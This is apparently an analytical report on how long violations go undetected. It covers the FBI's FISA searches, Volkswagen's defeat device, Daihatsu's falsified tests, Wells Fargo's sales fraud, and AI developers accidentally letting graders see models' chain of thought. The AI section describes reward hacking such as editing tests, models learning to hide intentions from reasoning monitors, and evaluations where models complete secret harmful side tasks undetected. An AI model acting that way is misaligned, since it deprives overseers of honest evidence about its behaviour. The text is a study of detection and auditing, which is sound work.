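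Searches may have fallen partly because analysts are skipping some they ought to run. FBI and Justice Department staff told the inspector general that this might be happening because of the paperwork or the fear of "FISA jail", their nickname for the penalties. Nobody has studied whether this is true, and none of the analysts interviewed said that it applied to them. A compliance rate would not reveal skipped searches, since it counts only the searches that analysts run.

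The main evidence that review works late is the delay between 2016, when the lawyers noticed the rise in violations, and 2021, when the FBI changed its software. Sampling doesn't explain this delay, because the lawyers had already found the pattern. Most of it was escalation lag, in which the lawyers recognized the violations but the people who could change the FBI's systems did not accept that they needed to. The lawyers and the FBI disagreed about what the rule meant. In 2021 the court called the FBI's reading "unreasonably lenient", and in April 2022 it noted that FBI staff, sometimes including managers, had insisted that improper searches were proper. EPIC's *DOJ Report Highlights Disagreements Between FBI DOJ on Key FISA Processes* (2022) describes an earlier inspector general's audit, which found that poor communication between the two sides had also substantially delayed reports to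 the court.

Reading more searches would have done little to shorten those years, but the FBI might have shortened them by acting on the NSA case. In January 2017, the government told the court that NSA analysts were breaking the rules partly because their searches included restricted data by default. The FBI's systems had the same kind of default. The bureau had chosen it so that analysts would not miss a threat, and kept it for more than four years after the government told the court about the NSA's problem.

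## When a company tests or investigates itself: Volkswagen, Daihatsu and Wells Fargo

The lawyers who found the FBI's improper searches had to tell a court about them. In a company, people who learn of a violation often report only to managers, some of whom may benefit from it. At the carmakers Volkswagen and Daihatsu, staff cheated on pollution and safety tests that regulators relied on. At the US bank Wells Fargo, investigators noticed in 2002 that sales staff were breaking the rules, but until 2016 the bank kept the sales goals that drove them to do it.

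### Volkswagen: software that recognized the test

To sell a model in the United States, a carmaker needs a certificate from EPA that the exhaust meets legal limits. It does most of the testing in its own laboratory and sends EPA the results. EPA repeats some of the tests using the same procedure, in which the car stands on rollers and a driver follows a fixed sequence of speeds while instruments measure the exhaust.

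The fixed sequence makes results comparable between cars, but it also makes the test easy to recognize. From 2008, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected when the car was being tested. EPA's notice of violation of September 2015 lists the signs the software used, including the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the position of the steering wheel, which nobody turns when a car is tested on rollers. During a test, the software ran the emission controls at full strength. On the road it weakened them, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs and contribute to smog.

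US law bans such software, which regulators call a "defeat device". Carmakers must also tell the EPA about any software that weakens emission controls in normal driving, but Volkswagen did not disclose its software in its applications.

EPA could have repeated the official test on every Volkswagen in the country without exposing the violation, because each car would have switched into its clean mode during the test. Honest testers from outside the company would have gotten the same clean results as Volkswagen's own staff unless they had changed the test.

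#### The road tests

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organization, commissioned researchers at West Virginia University to measure emissions from diesel cars on ordinary roads. The council wasn't looking for fraud, and it expected the American cars to be cleaner than European ones. In 2013 the researchers fitted portable instruments to three cars, and they published the results in May 2014.

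| Car | Nitrogen oxides on the road, compared with the US limit |
|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| BMW X5 | At or below the limit, except on a hilly rural route |

Both Volkswagens passed the standard test in a California government laboratory. The BMW's results showed that a diesel car could meet the limit in real traffic, which ruled out Volkswagen's easiest excuse. But the results didn't prove that Volkswagen had cheated, because a control system that wasn't designed to cheat can also work badly at speeds and temperatures outside the test.

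Volkswagen exploited this doubt for more than a year. It blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and in December 2014 it announced a recall of about 500,000 cars for a software update. California's regulator tested updated cars and found they still polluted too much. Regulators then refused to certify the 2016 diesel models. In August 2015 a Volkswagen employee told California officials about the software, against supervisors' instructions.

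| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2006 | Engineers start designing the software |
| 2008 | The first affected cars go on sale in the United States (onset) |
| May 2014 | The university researchers publish their road tests |
| 3 September 2015 | Volkswagen admits to regulators that it used a defeat device (disclosure) |
| 18 September 2015 | EPA announces the violation to the public |

The detection lag was zero, because Volkswagen's engineers knew what the software did before they installed it. The escalation and disclosure lags were both about seven years and ended together, because the regulators were the first people known to have had both the authority and the will to stop the violation. The regulators had no warning for almost six of those years. They then had the road test results for 16 months without an explanation for them.

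The account of what employees knew comes mainly from a statement of facts that Volkswagen accepted when it pleaded guilty to US criminal charges in 2017. The company hired the law firm Jones Day to investigate but never published a report. Martin Winterkorn, the chief executive at the time, has denied wrongdoing. If he did not know, the violation also went undetected at the top of the company for most of those seven years.

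### Daihatsu: false records from the test department

Volkswagen's cars genuinely passed the official tests. Daihatsu, Toyota's small-car subsidiary, falsified some of the tests and results themselves.

In April 2023 Daihatsu admitted rigging crash tests for 88,000 cars made in Thailand and Malaysia, according to CarSifu's *Toyota vows reform after affiliate Daihatsu caught in safety scandal*. The company discovered the problem after a whistleblower's report, according to ARY News' *Daihatsu to halt all vehicle shipments*. It informed regulators, stopped shipping the affected models, and in May disclosed a problem with a second side-collision test.

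Daihatsu also commissioned an outside committee, which reported in December. Toyota's *Notice of Additional Procedural Irregularities by Daihatsu in Certification Applications* (2023) states that the committee found 174 further irregularities in 25 test categories, affecting 64 vehicle models and three engines. They included false reports of headrest impact tests and false test speeds. Fortune (2023) reported that some of the cars carried Toyota, Mazda or Subaru badges.

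| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1989 | Earliest known irregularity, on one model that Daihatsu no longer makes |
| 2014 onwards | Irregularities become much more common |
| April 2023 | Daihatsu admits to rigged side-collision tests after a whistleblower's report |
| 20 December 2023 | The committee reports 174 more irregularities, and Daihatsu halts shipments of all its models |

Daihatsu's oldest irregularity went undetected for 34 years, from 1989 to 2023, but most of the misconduct seems to date from 2014 or later, so it went undetected for nine years or less. The 88,000 cars in the April admission had all gone on sale within the previous year. Comparing Daihatsu with another company would require a starting date for each of the 174 items.

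When testers knowingly recorded a false result, the detection lag was zero. Some testers may instead have copied what their colleagues had always done without realizing that it broke a rule. In that case, the lag would have lasted until somebody compared the practice with the regulations.

The committee's chair, Makoto Kaiami, described the workplace as a "black box" where staff were under too much pressure to be able to report problems upward, and he criticized senior managers for not being involved with the workers. This distance probably also helps explain why internal audit had not examined the test department. Auditors usually choose areas that seem risky, and a test department that delivers passing results on time gives distant managers little reason for concern.

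An audit of the paperwork might have found nothing anyway. A false test speed looks the same in a report as a true one, so an auditor would have had to attend the crash test or check the original sensor data. Repeating the test would also have meant destroying another car.

The whistleblower reported a small part of the misconduct, but within eight months the committee had found problems that had gone unnoticed for years or decades. In the NSA's review of its phone-records program, one discovery similarly led to a wider search, which turned up many more. Kaiami's panel did not hold Toyota responsible and thought Daihatsu had been trying to meet expectations it had set for itself.

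### Wells Fargo: misconduct that investigators already knew about

Wells Fargo gave its branch employees goals for selling products such as checking accounts and credit cards. Managers ranked branches by sales and, in some areas, phoned several times a day to ask about progress. Senior managers often expected only half of the regions to meet their targets. Under this pressure, thousands of employees broke the rules, many by opening accounts without the customer's consent. Some also moved a customer's money into a new account so that the customer appeared to be using it, a practice the bank called "simulated funding".

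The fullest account is Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), which the bank's independent directors prepared with the help of the law firm Shearman & Sterling. The lawyers conducted 100 interviews and searched more than 35 million documents. But the directors published the report two weeks before shareholders voted on whether to keep them, and *One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) criticizes it as only nominally independent. The directors had an interest in showing that managers had misled them, so the report's claims about this deserve more caution than its account of the investigators' files.

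#### Ten years of reports

In 2002 Wells Fargo's internal investigators noticed an increase in "gaming", the bank's term for manipulating sales to meet goals or earn bonuses. That summer they found that almost everyone at a Colorado branch had gamed a sales campaign, in some cases by issuing debit cards without customers' consent. Tellers said managers had told them to do it or supported it. The bank's insurance against employee dishonesty normally required it to fire everyone involved, which would have left the branch with almost no staff. Several employees were fired or resigned, and the insurer agreed to make an exception for the rest. A task force then introduced ethics training and resolved to hold employees "strictly accountable".

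In August 2004, a manager in Wells Fargo's investigations unit reported that gaming cases had risen from 63 in 2000 to a projected 680 in 2004, and firings from 21 to 223. The manager concluded that employees felt they could not meet their sales goals without cheating and feared losing their jobs if they missed them. Two other banks had greatly reduced such firings by changing their sales incentives. The report recommended that Wells Fargo consider reducing or eliminating its sales goals, which it did 12 years later.

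The chief auditor, a senior employment lawyer and several managers in personnel and sales received the report. The directors' investigation found no evidence that any of them passed it to anyone more senior. That December the task force sent a memo about its work to Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the regional branches, but left out the August findings.

The same thing happened in 2011, when 13 employees fired from a California branch wrote to John Stumpf, the chief executive, that their managers had condoned the practice and that it was going on across the bank. Wells Fargo set up another task force. In 2012 a project team advised Tolstedt's senior managers to stop raising sales goals. The managers lowered the goals slightly for 2013, but not enough to make them attainable. Allegations of sales misconduct rose from 288 in the second quarter of 2007 to 1,469 in the last quarter of 2013.

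#### Why the warnings stopped

Many people at Wells Fargo noticed the misconduct, but they usually dealt with it one employee at a time. After an investigator confirmed that someone had cheated, the bank fired that person, the investigator closed the case, and the next investigation started from the beginning.

Each department also judged the problem by the part it handled. The employment lawyers looked at the cost of lawsuits by fired employees, which had settled for less than a million dollars in total over a year and a half. The personnel department had records of the firings but no way to combine them. The word "gaming" made it sound as if the staff were cheating the bank out of bonuses. Until the city of Los Angeles sued in 2015, managers did not recognize that simulated funding could cost customers money in fees.

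When Stumpf learned in late 2013 that the bank was firing about 1% of its branch employees each year for sales misconduct, he took this as good news, reasoning that 99% were doing their jobs properly. But the 1% included only the people the bank had caught. If investigators caught one offender in three, 3% of the staff would have been cheating each year. The share who had cheated at some point over several years would be higher, particularly because the bank was replacing more than 30% of its branch staff annually.

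Claudia Russ Anderson, the risk officer for Tolstedt's division, still makes a similar argument. In American Banker's *OCC settles its last remaining Wells Fargo case for $0*, she points out that 5,300 firings in five years is less than one per branch per year. According to the article, executives had taken steps that reduced the number of employees flagged for misconduct, so the figure is a poor measure of how many were cheating.

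Some managers held information back. Tolstedt told a regional manager to stop discussing sales pressure with the bank's chief risk officer. Russ Anderson complained to Michael Bacon, the head of corporate security, that his reports made the problem sound "so much worse than it is". Tolstedt and Bacon declined interviews for the directors' report, so its account of their conversations depends on emails and other people's memories.

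More warnings would not necessarily have helped. Suppose a warning has to pass through four people, each of whom passes on 70% of what they hear. About 24% of warnings then reach the top. If ten warnings travel by independent routes, there is a 94% chance that at least one arrives. But if all ten pass through the same four people, a manager who dismisses the first will probably dismiss the tenth for the same reason, much as an audit with a blind spot misses the same violations each time it is repeated.

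#### What internal audit tested

Internal audit is supposed to avoid this problem by reporting directly to the board. At Wells Fargo, auditors mostly tested whether the bank detected and punished misconduct, and they rated these controls "Effective" in 2011 and again in December 2013. They later explained that they were comfortable with the second rating because the bank investigated violations and fired the people responsible. By that reasoning, even a growing number of firings would be a sign that the controls were working.

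The auditors also reviewed branch employees' pay plans in 2012. They concluded that measures of service and sales quality adequately balanced the incentive to sell, but they based this conclusion mainly on the plan documents and interviewed no bankers. Until 2014 they relied on the branch division's own inspectors instead of visiting branches themselves. They rated the division's culture "Strong" in 2013 and 2014.

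In July 2012, Bacon emailed senior auditors about "a spike in egregious Sales Integrity matters". None followed it up, and one later said he had assumed Bacon was doing so.

#### What the board heard

The audit committee of Wells Fargo's board had received scattered references to sales misconduct since at least 2002. They appeared in quarterly packages alongside embezzlement and expense fraud, and one regular report in those packages ran 50 to 150 pages. The directors could have asked about sales misconduct, but nobody had marked it as important.

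This changed after the Los Angeles Times published articles about the bank's sales practices in October and December 2013. In February 2014, management listed the practices as a high risk in its reports to the board. A year later it lowered the rating to medium, and the auditors told the audit committee that their reviews of the subject had found no reportable issues.

When the Los Angeles city attorney sued in May 2015, the board's risk committee asked for a full account, including the number of employees fired. The draft presentation included the 1% figure, but it was removed during a call between the branch division and the bank's lawyers. None of the participants interviewed could remember why. Emails suggest that Russ Anderson called the figure unreliable and that Tolstedt backed her, although the head of internal investigations had defended the data.

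On 19 May the committee heard that 230 employees had lost their jobs as a result of one investigation. The investigators counted 2,522 firings and resignations for 2013 and 2014, about 11 times as many. Several directors came away believing the problem was largely confined to Southern California. The audit committee didn't receive accurate totals for 2014 and 2015 until May 2016.

The rest of the board learned the scale of the firings from the settlements that September. The bank agreed to pay $185 million over as many as 2.1 million unauthorized accounts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Wells Fargo sales practices report*. Five days later, it announced that it would drop its sales goals.

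| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Spring 2002 | Employees at the Colorado branch issue debit cards without consent (earliest dated case in the directors' report) |
| Summer 2002 | Internal investigators find out (recognition) |
| August 2004 | An investigations manager blames the sales goals |
| October 2013 | The Los Angeles Times publishes its first article (public disclosure) |
| February 2014 | Management lists sales practices as a noteworthy risk for the board |
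| 8 September 2016 | The bank settles, and the board learns of about 5,300 firings |
| 1 October 2016 | The bank ends its sales goals |

Counting from the Colorado case, the detection lag was a few months and the disclosure lag to the public was about 11 years. The escalation lag depends on when the problem reached somebody willing to stop it. Stumpf heard about the Colorado branch in 2002 but defended the sales model for years afterwards, so the escalation lag didn't end then. The board received its first clear warning after 11 and a half years and learned the full number of firings after 14 years.

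These figures treat the misconduct as a single continuing violation. If each unauthorized account counts as a separate violation, the bank found some quickly and never found others. It also reported some cases to the authorities as suspicious activity, so the government may have had reports of many cases well before anyone described the pattern.

#### The case against the auditors

In 2020, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, brought charges against several former Wells Fargo executives, including David Julian, the chief auditor, and Paul McLinko, who was responsible for auditing the branches. The OCC's *Final Decision of the Comptroller of the Currency*, issued on 14 January 2025, followed a 38-day hearing with more than 3,000 exhibits.

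The OCC found that both men had known about the misconduct since 2013 and had recklessly failed to plan audits that would detect it. It accepted the audit of December 2013 as adequate. But in 2014 the auditors tested sales by telephone and online, while employees were opening the unauthorized accounts in branches. Between 2014 and 2016 they planned only one audit that would have directly covered the problem in branches, and in October 2015 they removed sales practices from it. (Another passage in the decision gives October 2016, but this must be a mistake, because Julian said he learned of the change in March 2016.)

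In November 2015 and February 2016, after the change, Julian told the board's audit committee that this audit would focus on account opening and sales practices. He said he didn't know about the change at the time. Even if that is true, the chief auditor's reports to the board described a test that his own department had dropped, much as the NSA's reports had described an alert list that didn't exist.

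Julian argued that his staff had kept watch over the sales business through "business monitoring", which he considered appropriate while the bank was changing its controls. The OCC replied that monitoring tracked the level of risk, which everyone already knew was high, but did not test whether the controls worked. McLinko's expert testified that his audit planning met professional standards, but the OCC rejected this defense too. On 12 September 2016, four days after the settlements, Julian wrote that he would like to say the auditors had tested for this kind of activity, but "I don't think we did".

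The OCC fined Julian $7 million and McLinko $1.5 million, and both men appealed. On 25 April 2025, under new leadership, the OCC (2025) settled with Julian for $100,000 and McLinko for $50,000. Inman's *$18.5M in fines imposed on former Wells Fargo execs prove elusive* (2025) reported that both men also accepted orders governing their future conduct but did not admit wrongdoing. Later that year, the agency settled its last case, against Russ Anderson, whom it had fined $10 million and banned from banking. She paid nothing, and the settlement lifted the ban.

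Russ Anderson sees this outcome as proof that the case against her had no merit. The OCC maintains that all its actions were justified. Christopher McNeil, the retired judge who heard the cases, speculated to American Banker that the agency did not expect the appeals courts to support it. No appeals court ruled on the finding that the auditors had been reckless, so it is open to dispute. The gaps in the audit plan are better established, because Julian had conceded in writing that the audits weren't designed to test sales practices.

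### Which delay was longest, and who ended it

The time needed to detect violations made up little or none of the known delay at Volkswagen and Wells Fargo, and probably little of it at Daihatsu. It made up about 95% of the delay in the NSA's phone-records program.

At Volkswagen, the people who knew about the violation were deceiving the regulator, and outsiders ended it by measuring the exhaust in a way that the software did not recognize as a test. At Daihatsu, detection was delayed mainly because employees did not report problems to their superiors. An employee eventually disclosed some of the violations, and an outside committee uncovered the rest. Wells Fargo's investigators reported the misconduct many times, but the bank did not drop its sales goals until a newspaper, a city attorney and federal regulators had all become involved.

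These three cases are famous partly because they lasted so long, so they can't show how long a typical violation lasts. The median fraud in ACFE's study lasted only 12 months. The cases also give a biased picture of who ends violations, because few people outside Volkswagen would have heard about the software if internal auditors had found it in its first month and had it removed.

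## A rule broken in AI training: grading the chain of thought

Many people at Volkswagen and Wells Fargo knew about those companies' violations. In 2026 two AI developers, Anthropic and OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), disclosed violations that apparently nobody had noticed as they happened. Each company had set itself a rule against letting a model's written reasoning influence the scores it received in training, so that the company could later read the reasoning with some confidence in it. Both broke the rule in several models because of errors in their training systems.

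### Why the reasoning should not affect the score

Many AI models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. A person or another AI model can monitor it for signs of trouble, such as a plan to fake a result.

Developers train these models partly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a huge number of tasks, and each attempt is called an episode. A grader scores each episode, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring behavior more likely. The grader may be a simple program that checks the answer or another AI model that reads the attempt.

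Models sometimes get a high score without doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking. In *CoT Monitoring*, a March 2025 paper, OpenAI researchers wrote that as the company scaled up training, its models found hacks that were more complex and harder to detect. The only general remedy so far was for people to watch for hacks, and the researchers doubted that people could keep up. Monitoring the chain of thought looked like a promising alternative.

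Penalizing a model for writing down bad intentions can make its misbehavior harder to detect. Suppose a model cheats on programming tasks by editing the tests that check its code. In half of the episodes it first writes that it will change the tests, and in the other half it changes them without comment. A grader that sees only the test results gives both halves the same high score. If the grader also reads the reasoning and marks down the admissions, training favors the episodes without them. The model continues to cheat but stops writing about it, and anyone monitoring its reasoning may think it has improved.

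OpenAI's experiments produced a similar result, according to a summary in the forum post *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*. When researchers rewarded models for hacks but punished them for reasoning openly about the hacks, the models learned to hack in ways the monitors missed. Later in 2025, Mikulik and colleagues warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that this kind of monitoring may be fragile and recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect it.

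The damage can occur even if nobody designs a penalty. If an AI grader told to reward polite, harmless answers can see the reasoning, it might mark down an episode because the reasoning mentions something harmful.

### How the rule can break without a visible sign

The record of an episode contains the task, the reasoning, the model's actions and its final answer. Software has to remove the reasoning before sending the record to the grader. If a programmer forgets this step for one set of tasks, the grader still returns scores, training continues without crashing, and the model gets better at the tasks.

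Other checks can easily miss the error. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on its model Claude Mythos Preview, describes two checks on the training. Before training, the company examined its environments (sets of tasks with the software that runs and scores them) for opportunities to cheat and for instructions that didn't match the scoring. During training, it monitored episodes for bad behavior. When Anthropic tested a key part of this monitoring on realistic reward hacks, that part caught about 90% of them often enough to raise a serious alarm.

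An environment can pass both checks while its grader reads the model's reasoning, because the tasks may offer no opportunity to cheat and the model may behave well in every episode. Neither check covers this error, just as the NSA's reviews did not cover the alert list.

### Anthropic's errors

Anthropic trained some of its earlier models before its policy was clear. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and safety, Anthropic wrote that it had tried to avoid directly influencing the content of the reasoning during reinforcement learning, as it had with the Claude 4.5 models. For earlier models, parts of the training could in principle have penalized some kinds of unwanted content in the reasoning.

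Claude Opus 4 was one of those earlier models. The training process exposed its reasoning too, according to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a commentary by the AI safety research organization Redwood Research. Redwood attributes the exposure to Anthropic's unclear priorities about whether to avoid it. Without a clear rule, a violation has no start date, so Opus 4's detection lag can't be measured. Its reasoning may still be less trustworthy, for the same reason as the later models' reasoning.

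| Model | Policy on grading the reasoning | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Unclear | The training process exposed the reasoning |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Avoid it | One error affected less than 0.01% of episodes, and the error later found in Mythos Preview also affected this model |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Avoid it | The error later found in Mythos Preview also affected this model |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Avoid it | An error affected about 8% of episodes |

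Anthropic disclosed the smaller error in the Opus 4.6 system card in February 2026. The error affected fewer than one episode in 10,000, mostly late in training. In every affected episode, a simulated user asked for a long report on a topic related to misuse. Such episodes were rare, but they are where candid reasoning would be most useful for monitoring.

Anthropic reported the larger error in its risk update of 7 April 2026. In about 8% of the episodes used to train Mythos Preview, the scoring code had access to the model's reasoning. The affected tasks were operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. In some cases the reasoning reached a preference model, an AI model that rates the quality of answers.

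The same error had affected Opus 4.6, so the February figure of less than 0.01% understated that model's exposure. Anthropic corrected the system card on four dates from 6 February to 6 March, mostly to change test scores and wording, and none of the listed corrections concerns the larger error. This suggests that the people responsible for the card did not know about it. The April report's description of the error does not include when or how Anthropic found it.

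Anthropic disclosed the smaller error promptly, but it should also have asked whether other environments had the same problem, just as EPA expects a company to consider its other plants. Anthropic may have done so and found the larger error that way. If so, it did not finish the search in time for the February system card.

### OpenAI's search of past training runs

On 8 May 2026 OpenAI announced, in a post shared by its president (Brockman, 2026), that it had found "a limited amount of accidental CoT [chain of thought] grading" in the training of released models. According to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, OpenAI found the grading by building a system that automatically detects training on the chain of thought and applying it to earlier training runs. OpenAI had shown Redwood an early draft of its analysis.

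This look-back scan found that AI graders had read the reasoning during part of the training of several recent models. Redwood's review discusses GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the episodes, although Redwood was unsure whether that was 1.5% of all the model's reinforcement learning or of only one part.

OpenAI could look for the error in models it had already trained because it had records to search, which the FBI lacked for its participants filter.

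OpenAI has worded its rule in several ways, and the wording affects what counts as a violation. In March 2026 it reaffirmed a commitment not to apply direct "optimization pressure" to the reasoning of its most advanced models, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*. Optimization pressure means a training signal that makes some reasoning more likely and some less likely. On its alignment blog, OpenAI says it aims to avoid "strong" pressure. In the May announcement, it wrote that it avoids penalizing misaligned reasoning.

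If a grader lowers one score because of something in the reasoning, it breaks the rule as worded in March, but it may not break a rule against strong pressure. An auditor would find it much easier to apply a rule that bans any grader input containing the reasoning, whatever the grader does with it.

Before the announcement, Redwood Research had praised OpenAI for "seemingly succeeding" in keeping its models' reasoning out of the scoring. The praise was reasonable at the time, since OpenAI's models often described their bad intentions openly. But outsiders could not see the grader inputs, and OpenAI's own staff apparently needed a new tool to find the problem.

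### How long the errors went unnoticed

The public dates allow only rough bounds on the delays. An error in a model's training must have begun before the company finished the model, so the delay is at least the time from the model's completion to the disclosure.

| Error | Model finished by | Public disclosure | Minimum time before the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's smaller error (Opus 4.6) | 6 February 2026 | 6 February 2026 or slightly earlier | No useful minimum |
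| Anthropic's larger error (Opus 4.6) | 6 February 2026 | 7 April 2026 | 60 days |
| OpenAI's error (GPT-5.4 Thinking) | March 2026 | 8 May 2026 | More than five weeks |

The true delays were longer because the training took place before these dates. The delay for Opus 4.6 also has a rough maximum. Anthropic started the model's training with examples of reasoning written largely by Claude Opus 4.5, and the version of Opus 4.5 named in the system card is dated 1 November 2025. If the reinforcement learning of Opus 4.6 began after that date, the larger error had affected the model for at most about five months when Anthropic disclosed it. The maximum would be longer if an earlier version of Opus 4.5 wrote the examples, which is possible.

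Dividing these periods into detection and disclosure lags would require knowing when somebody recognized each error. If Anthropic's staff found the larger error just after they released Opus 4.6, the company knew about it for two months before telling the public. If they found it in early April, almost all of the delay was detection lag. For the same reason, the dates can't show whether OpenAI already knew about its error when it reaffirmed its rule in March.

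The delay mattered more than the number of days suggests because the error also affected Anthropic's next, more capable model, Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, an early version was available for use inside the company on 24 February, so Anthropic was training it while the error was still unknown or at least undisclosed.

Correcting the code does not undo the effects either. Developers often train a new model on text from older ones. If an older model has learned to leave things out of its reasoning, a newer model may learn to do the same from that text, even if no grader sees the newer model's reasoning.

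### What 100 random episodes would have shown

Redwood Research argues that someone at Anthropic would probably have caught the larger error by reading 100 random samples of the graders' exact input. The sampling formula supports this.

| Share of episodes affected | Chance that 100 random episodes include one | Episodes needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 8% (Mythos Preview) | More than 99.9% | 36 |
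| 1.5% (GPT-5.4 Thinking) | 78% | 199 |
| 0.01% (upper limit for the smaller error in Opus 4.6) | 1% | About 30,000 |

A sample of 100 episodes would almost certainly have included one with the larger error but none with the smaller one. Redwood makes the same distinction and adds that the smaller error could still have affected the model's behavior, because it was concentrated near the end of training.

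An auditor could find the violation only by reading what the grader received. The full record of an episode is supposed to contain the reasoning, so its presence there is not evidence of a violation. The auditor would also have to know that the grader should not see any reasoning. Redwood suspects that poor communication about this goal may have been part of the problem.

The sample also has to cover every kind of task, because Anthropic's larger error was confined to three groups of tasks. Before the first training run, there may be no representative sample. In that case, the audit might catch the error only after one model has been trained, in time to protect the next one.

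#### Sampling environments instead of episodes

An auditor could find rare errors with far fewer checks by sampling environments instead of episodes. The fault is in the code, so a faulty environment will probably expose the reasoning to the grader in most or all of its episodes. Suppose one of a developer's 2,000 environments is faulty and supplies 0.01% of the episodes. Reading one episode from each environment would find the fault in 2,000 checks if it occurs every time. A random sample would need about 30,000 episodes for a 95% chance of finding it.

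Redwood also suggests focusing part of the audit on the most influential parts of training, such as the end. If the affected episodes, which make up 0.01% of the whole run, were all in its last tenth, they would make up 0.1% of that tenth. An auditor would then need to check about 3,000 episodes there for a 95% chance of finding one.

### Changing only the reasoning

Redwood Research proposes another test that software could run on a large number of episodes:

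1. Take a random finished episode.
2. Change the reasoning but leave the actions and the final answer exactly as they were.
3. Send both versions to the grader.
4. Compare the scores.

If the grader cannot see the reasoning, the change should not affect the score. For a simple scoring program, any difference would reveal a leak. An AI grader may give the same text a 7 one time and an 8 the next, so the auditor has to measure this normal variation first and then look for larger differences.

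If the software only rephrases the reasoning, a grader whose scores depend on admissions of cheating may give both versions the same score. Adding an admission of cheating to the reasoning would be a better test for that kind of grader. Even then, the reasoning might be in a grader's input but rarely affect its scores. Searching the input for the reasoning would catch this case, so it makes sense to run both tests.

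Redwood Research estimates that noticing the error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 should have taken a few hours, and that building a fairly reliable check for new environments would have taken one person a couple of weeks. It suggests, in what it calls wild speculation, that this didn't happen because many groups built environments in parallel and nobody was responsible for making sure that every environment hid the reasoning.

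These estimates benefit from hindsight. Before the first error, Anthropic could have run many other easy checks for faults that never occurred, and running them all would have taken a lot of work. But this excuse is much weaker after the company found the smaller error, because it then knew that reasoning could reach its graders by accident.

### Whether the errors changed the models

The most direct way to measure the effect of an error is to retrain the model without it and compare the two versions. This can be very expensive for a large model. OpenAI retrained GPT-5.4 Instant but not GPT-5.4 Thinking.

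#### OpenAI's evidence

According to Redwood Research, OpenAI had two main reasons to believe the error did little harm. Access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores. OpenAI also tracked a "monitorability score", which measures how well a monitor can recognize things about a model's behavior. The score stayed fairly constant during the affected stages of training, and the rerun of GPT-5.4 Instant showed no effect on it.

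OpenAI also described experiments in which researchers deliberately applied training pressure to the reasoning. The pressure did not change the properties of the reasoning that they measured. All but one of these experiments had more affected samples than any released model did.

Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. The reviewer wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the error would otherwise have caused about releasing the models. The remaining concern is about effects too small or too specific for these measurements to detect.

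OpenAI compared graders that could see the model's reasoning with graders that could not. The two groups agreed about as often as two graders that could not see the reasoning but had slightly different instructions. If graders with slightly different instructions disagree 3% of the time, as Redwood thinks plausible, the comparison can't rule out that seeing the reasoning changes 1% of the scores.

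A small effect could still matter in a very large training run. Redwood imagines a model that mentions a goal of seeking power in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and a grader that lowers the score only in those cases. The penalty would then apply to 1.5% × 0.1% of all episodes, or 15 in a million. (The review gives a figure ten times as high, apparently by mistake.) Over many episodes, the model could learn to stop mentioning the goal without changing the rest of its reasoning, so its monitorability score would stay the same.

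Whether 15 episodes in a million are enough depends on the size of the run, which OpenAI treats as commercially sensitive. Redwood Research guesses that the run might have contained ten trillion tokens (words or parts of words). If so, an effect on 1% of the affected episodes would still involve up to 1.5 billion tokens. Redwood thinks this could be more training than almost any published study has used to examine how quickly such pressure makes reasoning less reliable.

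OpenAI's staff told Redwood that the imagined scenario was unlikely but could not share their reasons. Redwood estimates about a 3% chance that the error taught the models to hide power-seeking goals or other concerning things. Even then, it expects that the models' reasoning would usually still reveal attempts to cause harm. The greater harm would be losing evidence of a model's bad goals before it acted on them.

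The review also shows how much an outside assessment can depend on what the company chooses to share. OpenAI answered Redwood's most important questions by adding information to its post. But the reviewer concluded that the evidence would not convince a reader who assumed OpenAI had selected the facts to make itself look good.

#### Anthropic's evidence

Anthropic wrote that it did not know whether the error had significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning. It thought it plausible that the error had some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets or to reason without showing its reasoning.

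One of its tests looked for a different problem, coded messages hidden in a model's reasoning. Anthropic trained one version of Opus 4.6 on the model's original reasoning about math problems and another on a paraphrase, which would have removed most codes. The two versions performed about equally well, so the reasoning probably contained no useful hidden code. This result doesn't rule out that a model could write in plain English and still leave out what a grader would penalize.

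In a test closer to the problem, Anthropic gave models an ordinary task and a secret harmful side task, and told them to complete both without looking suspicious to an AI monitor. Opus 4.5 mentioned the side task in its reasoning 74% of the time, and Opus 4.6 did so 26% of the time. Mythos Preview completed the side task undetected even while writing long chains of thought in about 3.8% of cases, compared with about 0% for earlier models.

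Grading the reasoning could produce this pattern, but so could greater ability, because a more capable model may be better at following an instruction to be discreet. The results therefore can't show how much of the change came from the error. The incomplete disclosure in February mattered because readers of the Opus 4.6 system card saw the fall from 74% to 26% without knowing about the larger error, a possible cause.

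Redwood Research doubts that the accidents are the main reason Anthropic's models reveal less of their thinking than OpenAI's. It suspects that Anthropic's models do not clearly separate their reasoning from their answers, so training that shapes the answers also shapes the reasoning. If so, these models might have been hard to monitor even if nobody had broken the rule.

### How serious the failures were

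Redwood Research is more worried about Anthropic's working practices than about these particular models. It expects errors of this kind to become more common, and people to have less time to check for them, as AI does more of the work of building new models. A company that can't be sure which tests it has kept separate from training may then trust safety results that training has distorted.

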